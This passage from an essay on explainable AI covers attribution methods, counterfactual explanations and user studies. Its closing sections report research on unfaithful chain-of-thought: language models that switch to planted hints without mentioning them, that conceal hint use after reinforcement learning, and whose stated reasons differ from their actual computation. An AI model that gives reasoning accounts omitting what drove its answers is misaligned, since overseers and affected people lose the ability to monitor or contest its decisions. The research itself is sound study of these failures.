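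These are worst cases, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on eight standard datasets, some with tables of features and others with images. For each dataset they trained ten networks to similar accuracy and sampled 20 test cases. To measure how a network actually behaved, they made 20 copies of a case and shifted one feature in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Then they checked whether the attributions could be used to tell if increasing the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

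Such mistakes could matter in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. Even a Shapley value of exactly zero doesn't imply this, because a feature's effects can cancel out in the average. The calculation can also be wrong. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions that a fast version of SHAP for tree models can give non-zero values to features that have no influence on the prediction.

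Rudin could cite all this to support her position, but the researchers themselves recommend another outside method, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. They used this method to get the correct answers in their experiments.

### Maps that ignore the model

Attributions for images are usually saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. Many of these methods use the network's weights, so they have more information than the clerk does, but nobody has to understand the weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned.

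In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. By the end, none of the learned weights remained, so a map that explained the network's decisions should have changed. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

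The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated gradients fell in between. Its map of a bird photograph still looked like a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost at once. So a person judging the maps by eye could have accepted an explanation of a network whose weights were random.

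Some saliency methods pass the 2018 test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes too far. Failing the test rules a method out as an explanation of what the network has learned, but a method that passes may still describe it incorrectly.

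A map of the pixels relevant to a network's decision may explain little, because it doesn't show how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, a network's map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as its map for why the same photograph might show a flute.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that a model must be understood before its decisions can be explained. Wachter and colleagues think these explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without an account of the model's internal logic.

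Their method looks for the smallest change that produces the desired result. If x is the applicant's data, f is the model and y′ is the desired score, it looks for new data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the method increases λ until the score for x′ is close enough. The second term, d, measures how far x′ is from the applicant's real data. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among people (its median absolute deviation) and add up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

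Suppose missed payments typically vary by 1 and debt ratios by 10 percentage points. Under rule A, removing the missed payment is a change of size 1, while lowering the debt ratio from 30% to 25% is a change of size 5/10 = 0.5. The closest counterfactual is therefore "With a debt ratio of 25% you would have got the loan". Under rule B, the applicant would need both changes, which have a total size of 1.5.

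Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The network has only 941 weights, but they considered its internal state difficult to convey. For each of five students, they asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade. For a white student who had scored 18.3 on the exam, a score of 34.9 would have been enough. For a black student who had scored 28, the answer was a score of 33.5 and being white.

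Anyone can check these answers by running the network on the altered data. A computer may use the weights to search for a counterfactual efficiently, but nobody has to know what the weights do. The researchers also learned from these explanations that the network treated black students differently, so in this case explaining individual predictions came first and contributed to understanding the model.

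The black student now knows a true and important fact about why their predicted grade was low. It would be odd to say that nothing has been explained to them because nobody had studied the network's 941 weights. People who think a model must be understood before its decisions can be explained can still deny that a counterfactual is an explanation, as Páez does, or say that running the network once counts as understanding it.

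### What counterfactuals leave out

Most decisions have several true counterfactual explanations. If debt ratios typically varied by 2 points instead of 10, the closest change under rule A would be to remove the missed payment, even though the lender's rule would be the same. Rudin adds that the best change for applicants is the one they can make most easily. One person may find it easier to save money, and another to get a better job. The lender usually doesn't know which is easier, and the applicant may only find out by trying. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which helps, but somebody still has to choose them. Leblanc notes that whoever provides an explanation may also have an interest in shaping it.

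Some of the changes in counterfactual explanations are impossible. In the law school experiment, an early version of the distance measure produced students with a race of 0.3 and with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by allowing race only two values and improving the measure. Students still can't change their race, though a counterfactual that changes it may give someone grounds to contest the decision. The method also treats features as independent, so it may recommend a higher income without accounting for how a new job could affect other entries in the applicant's file.

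Features that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have affected the decision. The white students' explanations mentioned only exam scores, although the network also used race. Under rule A, an applicant whose counterfactual mentions only their debt isn't told that the missed payment mattered just as much.

Counterfactuals do not describe a model's mechanism, however many are given. They are also true only of the current model. If an applicant reduces their debt to 25% and applies again next year, the lender may have retrained its network.

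### Finding an explanation and checking one

Some explanations are also very hard to compute. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many interpretability tasks are NP-hard or worse. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every instance of such a task in manageable time as models grow, and most doubt that one exists. As a result, nobody can guarantee faithful explanations except for very restricted kinds of model.

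Suppose a network uses 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and the lender wants to find five that guarantee a refusal whatever the others are. The lender can choose five facts in 142,506 ways. Checking one choice by brute force means running the network on all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations of the other 25 facts, so the whole search could take almost five trillion runs. Cleverer methods often need far fewer, but the hardness results make it unlikely that any method is fast in every case.

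These results favour the understanding-first side less than they might seem to. Adolfi and colleagues' proofs concern the search for small circuits inside a network, so people who want to explain decisions by looking inside have the same problem. A guarantee that holds for every possible applicant is also much harder to get than a true statement about one applicant, such as "With a debt ratio of 25% you would have got the loan", which takes one run of the model to check.

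The altered cases can also be unrealistic. LIME removes random words from a text or random patches from an image, and other methods combine values that never occur together in real people. The network does produce the outputs recorded for these cases, but they may be a poor guide to what it does with ordinary ones. The problem is worst for images, where a change that people can barely see can make a network put a photograph in a completely different class. Describing that change is technically a counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't help anyone understand the original decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore say that researchers need a better description of what real images are like before they can rely on counterfactual explanations for image classification.

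Researchers are still working out how to tell when such altered cases are good evidence. Zhong tests the framework mentioned earlier on three difficult cases, including a method concerned with the reliability of perturbations, which was chosen to represent problems with the quality of evidence. The framework records the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation. The lender, for example, might note which altered applicants it ran through the model and whether any real applicants resemble them. This wouldn't improve the evidence, and Zhong says that describing a method this way doesn't establish that its explanations are faithful. But an auditor could see how much of an explanation depends on applicants who couldn't exist.

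### A defence from science

Oh accepts many of the criticisms of post-hoc methods but thinks imperfect explanations can still produce knowledge. Scientists often learn from models they know are simplified. Oh says people can treat post-hoc explanations the same way, if they state where the simplifications are and test what follows from them.

Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks to recognise the disease from images of pancreatic tissue. They used attributions and similar methods to see which parts of the images mattered. Their best model relied on nerve structures and on two kinds of hormone-producing cell other than beta cells, which most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distance between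 fat cells and islets directly, allowing for age, sex and body mass index, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes.

This is a good argument for using attributions to generate hypotheses. But a measurement of tissue confirmed the hypothesis, and it would have been equally convincing if the attribution had misrepresented the network. The refused applicant's question is different because it is about the lender's model, not about something in the world that anyone can measure separately. Oh says the defence covers accessible models that people use for science, and acknowledges that it rests mainly on one case study and doesn't specify how accurate an explanation has to be.

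Oh also replies to Rudin more generally that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so people who accept its imperfections should also accept an imperfect explanation of an opaque model. This comparison overlooks that a lender using a short formula can tell an applicant exactly why it refused them, even if the formula is wrong about who repays their loans. If the lender uses a network, both the prediction and the post-hoc explanation of the refusal can be wrong.

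Leblanc suggests that people shouldn't have to choose between interpretable models and explanations. An interpretable model doesn't display everything people might want to know, such as what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision or which past customers most influenced the weights. Methods for explaining black boxes can help answer these questions about interpretable models too. Leblanc also claims, less convincingly, that people must trust explanations of black boxes blindly because they can only check one explanation against another. This is true of claims about a network's process, but an applicant who doubts a counterfactual can ask someone to run the network again with the changed inputs.

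### What can running the model settle?

Running an opaque model shows what it would have decided for a particular person with particular data. A few hundred more runs can show whether changing one feature, with everything else the same, ever changes that person's result. For such questions, explanations can be as accurate as any the lender could read from a formula, so Rudin is wrong that explanations of opaque models must be false.

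Questions about all applicants are harder to answer. One exception would refute "The lender refuses everyone with a missed payment", but confirming it could require an impossible number of runs, though sampling can provide good evidence. If the lender runs the network on 3,000 randomly chosen applicants with missed payments and it refuses all of them, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such applicants would get a loan. This is probably enough for most purposes, as long as future applicants resemble the sample.

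Questions about how the model reaches its decisions still can't be answered from outside, just as they couldn't be for the formula and the table that reproduces its answers. This supports the claim that a model must be understood before its mechanism can be explained, but not the claim that it must be understood before the applicant can be given the explanation they asked for.

The main practical weakness of running a model to explain its decisions is that it reveals only the effects of changes people think to test. Rudin describes a network that analysed chest X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. A tester who altered only the lungs in the images would not have discovered this. A saliency map, even one unreliable in other respects, might have drawn attention to the word, and the tester could then have covered the word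 and run the network again.

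## Do people make better sense of decisions when they can inspect the model?

People who can see a lender's formula have everything they need to work out why the lender refused an applicant, but they may still fail to do so. Researchers can test this by showing a model's workings to some people, hiding them from others, and comparing what the two groups can do.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a property that nobody can change or measure directly. Researchers can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of features in a model, and measure abilities that might depend on it. Four measures are common:

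- **Predicting the output:** a loan officer looks at an application and guesses what score the model will give it. Researchers call this simulating the model.
- **Noticing errors:** the officer sees a score that is badly wrong and has a chance to overrule it.
- **Deciding well:** the officer makes the final decision with the model's help, and researchers count how often it is right.
- **Self-report:** the officer rates how well they understood the model, or how confusing or satisfying they found it.

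These measures can disagree because they depend on different things. An officer who knows the lender's formula can predict every score. But if an applicant's one missed payment was the bank's mistake, the officer needs to know about the applicant to see that the score is wrong. Another officer might copy every recommendation the model makes, and so decide as well as the model does without understanding it.

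Self-reports are the least reliable of the four. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an automated assistant to teach people chess concepts. They conclude that most explanations, even poor or incorrect ones, make users more satisfied.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Within each group, half could see the model's weights and the other half saw only a black box. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their predictions for ordinary apartments were the same after rounding, so the main difference between the groups was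 how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. Another group had no model.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants.

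The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Since the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than it would have with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The apartment before it, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was a real one with a known price. People with no model estimated that price most accurately, and people who could see the weights estimated it least accurately.

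The other experiments changed the conditions to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the weights correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No significant difference |
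| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Seeing a simple formula didn't significantly increase people's weight of advice compared with the eight-feature black box.

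Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why showing people the weights did harm. First, people who were busy with the numbers may not have noticed the odd combination of rooms. Second, being good at predicting the model may have been a disadvantage. People who could see the weights correctly guessed that the model's price would be high, and their own estimates may have stayed close to that guess. People with the black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they started from a lower number. The fourth experiment found the same harm without the guessing step, so the second reason can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the warning fits the first reason better.

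Inspecting the model did help the researchers themselves. They chose apartments with extra bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice them, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a weakness in the model, not trying to estimate a price as the participants were.

### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared types of model in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They call certain types, such as decision trees and linear formulas, "interpretable". They use "explainability" to mean how accurately someone can predict and understand a model's output, which is closer to what others call interpretability.

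Two studies had 168 participants each. In one, people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a student would fail the final year, and in the other, people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP attributions. For each model, participants had to predict one output and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

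On average, people did no better with the interpretable models on either task and rated them significantly more confusing in both studies. Ratings of understanding also differed in the housing study, so Bell and colleagues understate their result when they summarise it as no difference on any of their four measures.

People who saw the decision tree had particular trouble naming the most important feature. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula chose correctly, as did 75 of the 88 who saw the black box with SHAP. The 76 people who saw the tree split mostly between three features, and at most 30 of them can have been right. Many seem to have picked the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch. These participants misread a small tree even though they had instructions, and researchers regularly give small trees as examples of interpretable models.

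The results don't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each person did each task only once per model, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The task about the most important feature was also badly worded, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. They showed people one house or student but asked about the model as a whole, and some people answered about that one case.

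Everyone in the study, including those given the black box, saw a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. The study therefore compared people who had only this chart with people who also had a formula or a tree. The results suggest that the formula or tree often didn't help, but they don't show that people can understand a model they know nothing about.

Bell and colleagues think too much information may have confused people. In the education study, those who reported confusion were worse at predicting outputs, except with the black box that had no SHAP attributions. But the researchers didn't assign people to be confused, and anyone who found the whole survey difficult would probably have reported more confusion and made more mistakes. People who weren't confused did well with the extra information, so for them a formula may be worth having.

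Bell and colleagues compare the black box to a television, which people can use without knowing how it produces a picture. The comparison fits the study's tasks, none of which required participants to say how the forest reached its answer.

### Explanations that anticipate the reader

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) varied what an explanation told people, rather than how much of the model they saw, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, which appeared at a conference in 2025. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys group activities indoors. The AI suggested pilates for her.

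One group read a "unilateral" explanation, which listed everything that made pilates suitable for Natalie. Another read a contrastive explanation, in which they learned that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers used a model of earlier participants' answers to predict what people would choose. A third group got a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise, a fourth made their own choice first and then read why the AI's was better, and the last had no AI.

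Everyone did five tasks without help, then 14 in their assigned condition, then five more without help. The scores on the last five, adjusted for the first five, show how much people had learned:

| Condition | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% |

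People who read about the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who read unilateral explanations, though the difference was only 0.4 questions out of five. Those who read unilateral explanations didn't learn significantly more than people who had no AI.

But while they had the AI's help, people did about equally well with either kind of explanation (56% and 58% correct). When the AI was wrong, both groups followed its bad suggestion 58% of the time. Across all the groups with AI, people got 14% of these tasks right, compared with 29% for people without AI. So a contrastive explanation can teach someone about exercise without making them better at catching the AI's mistakes. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

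None of the participants inspected a model. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and it was right about 71% of the time. But they also fitted an interpretable model, a weighted formula, to an exercise expert's choices. They used its weights to identify where two exercises differed, and GPT-4, a language model, turned the differences into sentences. For the unilateral explanations, GPT-4 received only the recommended exercise and supplied the reasons itself.

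This complicates the comparison, because some of the benefit may have come from the expert's weights rather than the contrast. But the random comparison also used the weights, and its group scored only two points higher than the unilateral group. The results are at least consistent with a two-step approach, where someone uses an interpretable model to find the relevant facts and then picks out those a particular reader has probably missed. Buçinca and colleagues found that this approach worked better for people more open to other views. They tested learning only immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last.

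### How good is the evidence?

User studies are rare in explainable AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluation of any kind in only 128 of 18,254 papers. That count is probably too low, because *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed machine learning papers and found that 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The survey left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

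Pičulin and colleagues also found that most of the studies they analysed have problems, such as being hard to reproduce, not discussing their limitations, or not comparing the explanation with a baseline or a placebo (something that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information). The participants and tasks tend to be unlike the real users and situations. Researchers also rely too much on functional evaluation, which scores explanations without asking any users.

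Other reviews have found similar problems. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) notes that many studies leave out basic information about participants, procedures or measures. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), very few studies in human-computer interaction check whether a question measures what it is supposed to. Two studies that both report "understanding" may therefore have measured different things. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) adds that researchers often reuse questionable procedures from earlier work. Zhong's list of recent surveys includes a review by Mangold and colleagues on designing and evaluating explainable systems with human users.

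The apartment experiments hold up fairly well against these criticisms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published their hypotheses in advance, used large samples, included a group with no model, and repeated their main result. But they didn't include a placebo, such as a screen full of irrelevant numbers. If people missed the extra bathrooms because numbers distracted them, the placebo should have done the same harm. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether seeing how the model works caused the mistakes or the crowded screen did.

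Bell and colleagues recruited people from the right professions and published their data, but they didn't use a placebo either. The random comparison in Buçinca and colleagues' study comes closest to one, because it has the form of a contrastive explanation but doesn't predict what people would think. It did only slightly worse than contrastive explanations that included the prediction, and the difference wasn't significant at the usual level (p = 0.09). The evidence that contrastive explanations help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help by anticipating the reader's mistake.

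The most serious criticism of all three studies is that their tasks were unlike real decisions. Participants spent a short time online with nothing at stake. A loan officer who used the same formula for two years might learn where it goes wrong or might stop checking it altogether, and none of the studies can show which.

### What do the experiments say about the two claims?

People who can see the weights of a simple model get better at predicting its output, which is a real benefit. But they don't reliably make better decisions or notice more errors, and some formats, such as the decision tree, can mislead them. These findings give good reason to doubt that an interpretable model is enough by itself.

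However, the experiments don't refute the claim that anyone who understands a model can explain its decisions, because looking at a model for a few minutes isn't the same as understanding it. The researchers who built the apartment model could easily explain that it overpriced the three-bathroom apartment because it adds a lot for each bathroom and doesn't account for how few bedrooms there are. Participants saw the same weights, but nobody had picked out the one that mattered.

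The experiments provide much less evidence about whether understanding is necessary, because the understanding-first claim doesn't require the people who receive an explanation to understand the model. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare explanations written by people who understand a model with those written by people who don't, and check both against what the model does, which none of these experiments did.

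Bell and colleagues' black box is the closest thing to a counterexample to the understanding-first claim, that a model must be understood before its decisions can be explained. Nobody had to follow all the trees in the forest to produce the chart of important features, and people with that chart predicted outputs about as well as people who also had a formula or a decision tree. This is evidence that users can predict a model's outputs without seeing how it works. But supporters of the understanding-first claim can reply that the chart, like the clerk's rerun, already counts as partial understanding, and that predicting an output isn't the same as explaining it.

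A false explanation can also do well on these measures. If the lender's network uses missed payments, and people with high debts tend to miss payments, applicants who wrongly believe that the network uses debt could still predict many of its decisions correctly.

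## If a language model states its reasons, has its decision been explained?

Suppose the lender hands its applications to a large language model, which refuses the applicant and writes, "The main reason is a missed payment last year." The applicant can understand this sentence, and the lender didn't need a separate method to produce it. But nobody, including the company that built the model, understands how it reached its decision. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. If the sentence explains the refusal, then a model's decision can be explained before the model is understood, and the understanding-first claim is false.

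Madsen and colleagues list models that produce both a prediction and an explanation as one of three emerging approaches to interpretability. They also warn that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in AI. Language models are well suited to produce such explanations because they learn to write from human text. The lender's model would probably write a letter like a loan officer's, whatever had led to the refusal.

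The clerk can still check part of the letter by rerunning the model without the missed payment. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the clerk should run it several times with the missed payment and several times without. It is harder to check whether the model reached its decision in the way the letter describes.

Reasons that a model writes after a decision can't have influenced it. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, can influence the answer, because the model produces each new word from all the text so far. But the chain of thought may still not describe correctly how the model reached that answer.

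### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanation of how it did a sum with its actual computation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

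The researchers traced the computation and found two other processes running in parallel. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers first found these processes with the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found them again when they traced the 95 in the conversation.

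Claude's reply correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe how Claude got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing in this process would make the explanation match the way the model adds.

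### How the tracing works

The trace is itself an explanation of an opaque model, so it needs checking too. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, describes the basic idea, which is to replace part of the model with something easier to read. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the procedure was roughly this:

1. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, with 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time.
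2. They worked out what a feature stands for by looking at texts in which it is active. For addition, they also plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
3. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. This produces an "attribution graph". The graph includes error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
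4. They removed the parts that contributed little, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They went back to the original model, suppressed or swapped some of the features, and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The last step, testing, is the most important because the graph strictly describes the substitute, not Claude. In one test, the researchers studied the feature for adding a 6 and a 9. This feature was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly, at least in this context.

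The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method takes the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one part of a prompt and not another. The experimental setup also guarantees some of the intervention results, so the researchers rely mainly on changes in the model's actual output.

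The trace is also better evidence of what the model did than of what it didn't do. The graph might have missed a weak carrying process, but it found two processes that Claude's reply left out, so the reply is a poor account of the computation either way.

A model's stated reasons may also be right. In another test, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered visual disturbances, adding that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but the graph showed that features for it were active and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.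 Preeclampsia, the reason Claude gave, was therefore at least part of why it had chosen visual disturbances.

Both of Claude's explanations are fluent and make medical or mathematical sense, so a reader with only the text could not tell that one described the computation much better than the other.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't trace every answer, but they can influence one and test whether the model's stated reasons include the influence. They usually ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. This test doesn't require anyone to understand the model, because the researchers introduced the influence themselves.

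In the best-known experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They also found that when reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, made models use hints more, the models' reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, embedded hints in over 9,000 test cases and also concluded that models systematically underreport them.

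Young's own experiment was broader. He gave 498 questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. One type only changed the order of the options, so there were no words for the reasoning to mention. The other five changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. He then had these cases judged in two ways, with quite different results:

| What the hint claimed | Hint mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint mentioned, according to keywords and a panel of models |
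|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search accepted any text with a phrase like "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that mentioned the professor's view but gave other grounds for the same answer could pass the keyword search and fail the stricter test. The stricter test is more useful to a refused applicant, who wants to know what decided their case and not just what the text mentioned.

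Rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size explained almost none of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 39% in the earlier experiment. Young thinks this may be because his hints were more explicit, his judge had a broader standard, or the company had updated the model. These percentages therefore shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of the models.

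An applicant would usually see only the final answer, which omitted the hint much more often than the reasoning did. In a rougher keyword analysis, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply with no account of the reasoning would have been normal. This may be a simpler explanation for the gap than suppression, which is how Young describes it.

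Language models judged the language models in both columns of the table, and Young did not compare their judgments with human labels. His rates therefore depend partly on one model's judgment of another. He also counted every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, though some answers may have changed without it.

### What the hint tests leave open

These experiments can show that a text left out a known influence, but not that the rest of it was true. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than how the model works inside.

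A planted hint is also an unusual influence. In an experiment that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Someone who studied only one kind of hint would badly misjudge how often the model mentions hints.

The omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used standard benchmarks with no hints added. One sign of unfaithful reasoning it describes is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

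Newer models may also use the clues less often. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used the clues in prompts "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, which made the tests less informative. The post itself takes a more favourable view of the tests. Using the clues less is a good sign for the model's answers, but it leaves researchers with fewer cases in which they know what caused the answer.

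*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also uses the remaining cases, in which the model keeps its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67% to 76% of the total, and many models failed to mention the cue here too. But an explanation doesn't need to mention a cue that had no effect on the answer. Leaving it out doesn't make the explanation false, though it does make the model harder to monitor.

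### Is a chain of thought an explanation at all?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers shouldn't treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They examined 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought and estimated that 244 present it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, the estimate was 17 out of 27.

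They call a chain of thought "faithful" only if it is sound reasoning, the conclusion depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. This is stricter than the usual sense, which requires only accuracy about the model. If the lender's model refused an applicant because of a mistake in its reasoning and reported the mistake exactly, the report would be accurate and useful for an appeal, but it would fail the first condition.

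The evidence that texts fail the other two conditions is more worrying. Besides the hint experiments, Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in their reasoning and then correct it without saying so. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

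A language model's stated reasons may leave out part of how it reached its answer, because the model processes information in many parts of the network at once, while a text presents one step after another. To find the square root of 144, for instance, it might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure and recognise similar problems. A short text will describe at most one of these. If researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the text and the model still answers 12, this suggests that the written step wasn't needed. But the model may have used that fact originally and reached the answer another way after the deletion.

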